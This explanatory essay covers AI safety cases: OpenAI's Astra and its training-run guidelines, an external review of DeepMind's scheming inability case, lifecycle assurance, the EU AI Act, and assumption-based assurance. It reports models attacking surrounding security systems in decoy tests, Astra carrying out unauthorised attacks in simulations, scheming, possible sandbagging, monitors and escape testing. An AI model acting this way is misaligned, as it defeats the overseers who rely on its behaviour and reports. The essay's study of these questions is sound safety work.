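OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and described it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. By then, OpenAI had replaced the inability argument with arguments about control and trustworthiness. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other software has to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI also built decoy targets into the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether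 a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, which is less reassuring. The institute tested an earlier version, which may explain part of the difference, but an argument that a model is trustworthy is weak if its good behaviour in one test doesn't carry over to another.

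The new arguments also depend far more on who uses the model and how. OpenAI limits access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky, and runs a monitor that can stop unauthorised actions. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops. An inability argument doesn't depend on these details. So as models become more capable, a safety case for a whole model has to include more about how it is used.

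OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want developers to make a new case that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December. They suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values, and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone.

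### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published one of the more detailed inability cases in 2025. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend, and concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm in this way. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of its own circumstances.
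2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in this argument (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

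Barrett and colleagues found little support for the first premise. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett's team considers this an intuitive analogy and offers two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both disasters required access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, but no stealth.

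Both disasters were accidents, and Knight Capital lost less than $1 billion, the amount the reviewers chose as one criterion for severe harm. The CrowdStrike example is still strong, because if one mistaken change can do that much damage under ordinary oversight, a model with the same access could presumably do it on purpose, in a single step, with very little to hide.

On the second premise, Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack these abilities in actual use. DeepMind had also not shown that the model was trying its best, so it might have been sandbagging.

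Much of the information the reviewers found missing was basic context. The published case didn't define "severe harm" or say whether "the model" included memory, tools and protective software. It covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. DeepMind published no analysis of hazards, and it acknowledged some objections without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable. These gaps lend some support to Dobbe, because the reviewers couldn't judge even an argument about inability without knowing where the model would work.

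The case also had no expiry date, even though it relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to create. For example, they want a model to understand its situation because that makes it a better product.

The reviewers did not know whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or published it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a release decision, which may be harsh. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing documents may exist. They also praised the case as unusually explicit. Most developers have published nothing outsiders could examine in this way.

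### Assurance before the model exists

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York object that AI developers write their safety cases too late. They note that the United Kingdom's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and that engineers in such industries maintain them from the start of development until they take the system out of service. The cases that AI researchers propose mostly explain why a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because its designers reduced the risk at every stage, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

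To reduce the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, Feakins and colleagues would start with the training data, which may contain dangerous information that developers can't completely remove. Training from human feedback can then make the model less likely to reveal that information. Since this training is imperfect, developers add more protection and record the remaining risk, which a named person must either accept or pay to reduce further. British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so this person can stop only when the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

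Feakins and colleagues also find mistakes in how AI researchers use the method. One template for a hacking case uses test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument for why those tests are enough. Many of the proposed cases also consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while a hospital would want to know about much smaller harms. Feakins and colleagues ask whether giving a model the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could do catastrophic damage.

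The comparison with aircraft is limited because inspectors can learn a lot about how an aircraft will fly from a careful record of its design, but developers discover much of what a model can do only after training. A model's design record is more useful for specific decisions, such as which data to leave out. Feakins and colleagues do not ask for a separate case for each use. Their example outline has a single top claim, that a "frontier AI system" does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it covers only two hazards.

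OpenAI has since moved towards earlier assurance. It argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

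IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, gives some details of the guidelines:

- Several senior managers review each case, including the heads of research and safety, and any of them can veto the run.
- The managers in charge of a run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious safety alert in time.
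- Staff must be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade other models.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure the plan would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would be far better than current practice. One weakness is that everyone the news report describes as having a veto works for OpenAI. The DeepMind review suggests that outsiders would find problems these managers might miss.

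By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and from there to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies on different protections at each stage. During training, it isn't yet sure how a model will behave, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring and gives the model no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training environment. After release, it has to rely more on the model's behaviour and on product controls.

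### How European law divides the work

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses both kinds of assurance. It regulates many AI systems according to their intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider intends. Annex III lists purposes that normally make a system "high-risk", such as selecting job applicants, grading students and judging creditworthiness. The same language model could therefore be part of a high-risk system at a recruitment agency and a much more lightly regulated one at a firm that uses it to draft emails.

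The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout the system's life, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also keep technical documents and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and security. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices.

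Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires providers to document each model and give companies that build on it enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, regardless of the tasks it is used for.

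OpenAI covers these models in a company-wide document, the Frontier Governance Framework. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally, if there is a risk of them getting around oversight.

Article 25 covers systems whose purpose changes. If a company takes a general-purpose system that isn't high-risk and uses it to select job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the associated duties. This rule relies on the company noticing that it has changed the purpose, and it is harder to apply when an agent starts ranking applicants as one step in a larger task.

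Dobbe criticised the Act's approach in February 2025, before the rules for general-purpose models applied. He argued that it relies on product standards, which focus on technical measures and can't cover how people and organisations use a system. He also thought large technology companies would benefit from standards that let them certify a general model for many uses at once. The duty to inform companies that build on a model could help with the first problem, but only if those companies know what to do with the information.

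### Combining the two

The car safety standard ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop and assure a chip before knowing which car will contain it. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, for example that another circuit will restart the chip if it hangs. The car maker must confirm each assumption before relying on the supplier's safety work.

A model's developer could do the same. It would argue that if the assumptions A hold, the model has a certain property G. A customer who confirms A for its own system can then rely on G, and needs new evidence only for hazards that G doesn't cover. Suppose the developer of the office assistant's model claims that it won't make unauthorised payments or carry out cyberattacks, under four assumptions (all invented for this example):

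| The developer assumes that | An accounting firm finds that | A hospital finds that |
|---|---|---|
| every payment goes through software that enforces a limit | this is true | the assistant has no access to payments |
| requests are in English, French or German | this is true | some patients write in Welsh |
| the developer's monitor can read the model's reasoning | its clients agree to this | confidentiality rules forbid it |
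| a qualified person approves anything irreversible | the owner approves large payments | doctors have no time to check every letter |

The firm can rely on the developer's claim. The hospital would have to change its system, ask the developer to extend the case, or use something else. Even if it solved all three problems, it would still need its own evidence about missing allergy warnings, because the developer's claim doesn't cover them.

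This arrangement would let each side do the work it is better placed to do. The developer has the expertise to test for hacking and needs to do it only once for each version, while the hospital knows its patients. But a developer could write assumptions so strict that hardly any customer meets them, then blame the customer when something goes wrong. Dobbe warns against shifting responsibility this way. Once developers know about a malfunction, they can foresee the harm, and he thinks it unrealistic to expect untrained users to prevent it.

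Customers also can't check some assumptions themselves. A hospital can find out which languages its patients use, but not whether attackers have found a better way to get past the model's safeguards. The developer would have to watch for that and tell its customers when an assumption no longer holds. If people can download the model and remove its safeguards, the developer can't rely on assumptions about control at all, and has to argue that the model is unable to cause harm or can be trusted not to.

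Updates would regularly cause trouble because the owner of a model can change it without its customers knowing. The developer could tie each safety case to one version and keep that version available until customers have repeated their checks. Lee and colleagues propose software to help with the record-keeping. One tool would update a safety case after every round of tests, another would help regulators or accredited outsiders examine it, and a shared registry would store the approved versions. If one hospital reported that an assumption had failed, others using the same model could find out from the registry.

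A single check before use may not be enough for an agent, because one that can install new tools could make an assumption false after the hospital has confirmed it. The surrounding software then has to enforce the assumption at every step, much as the verified version of PocketFlow does with its list of approved tools.
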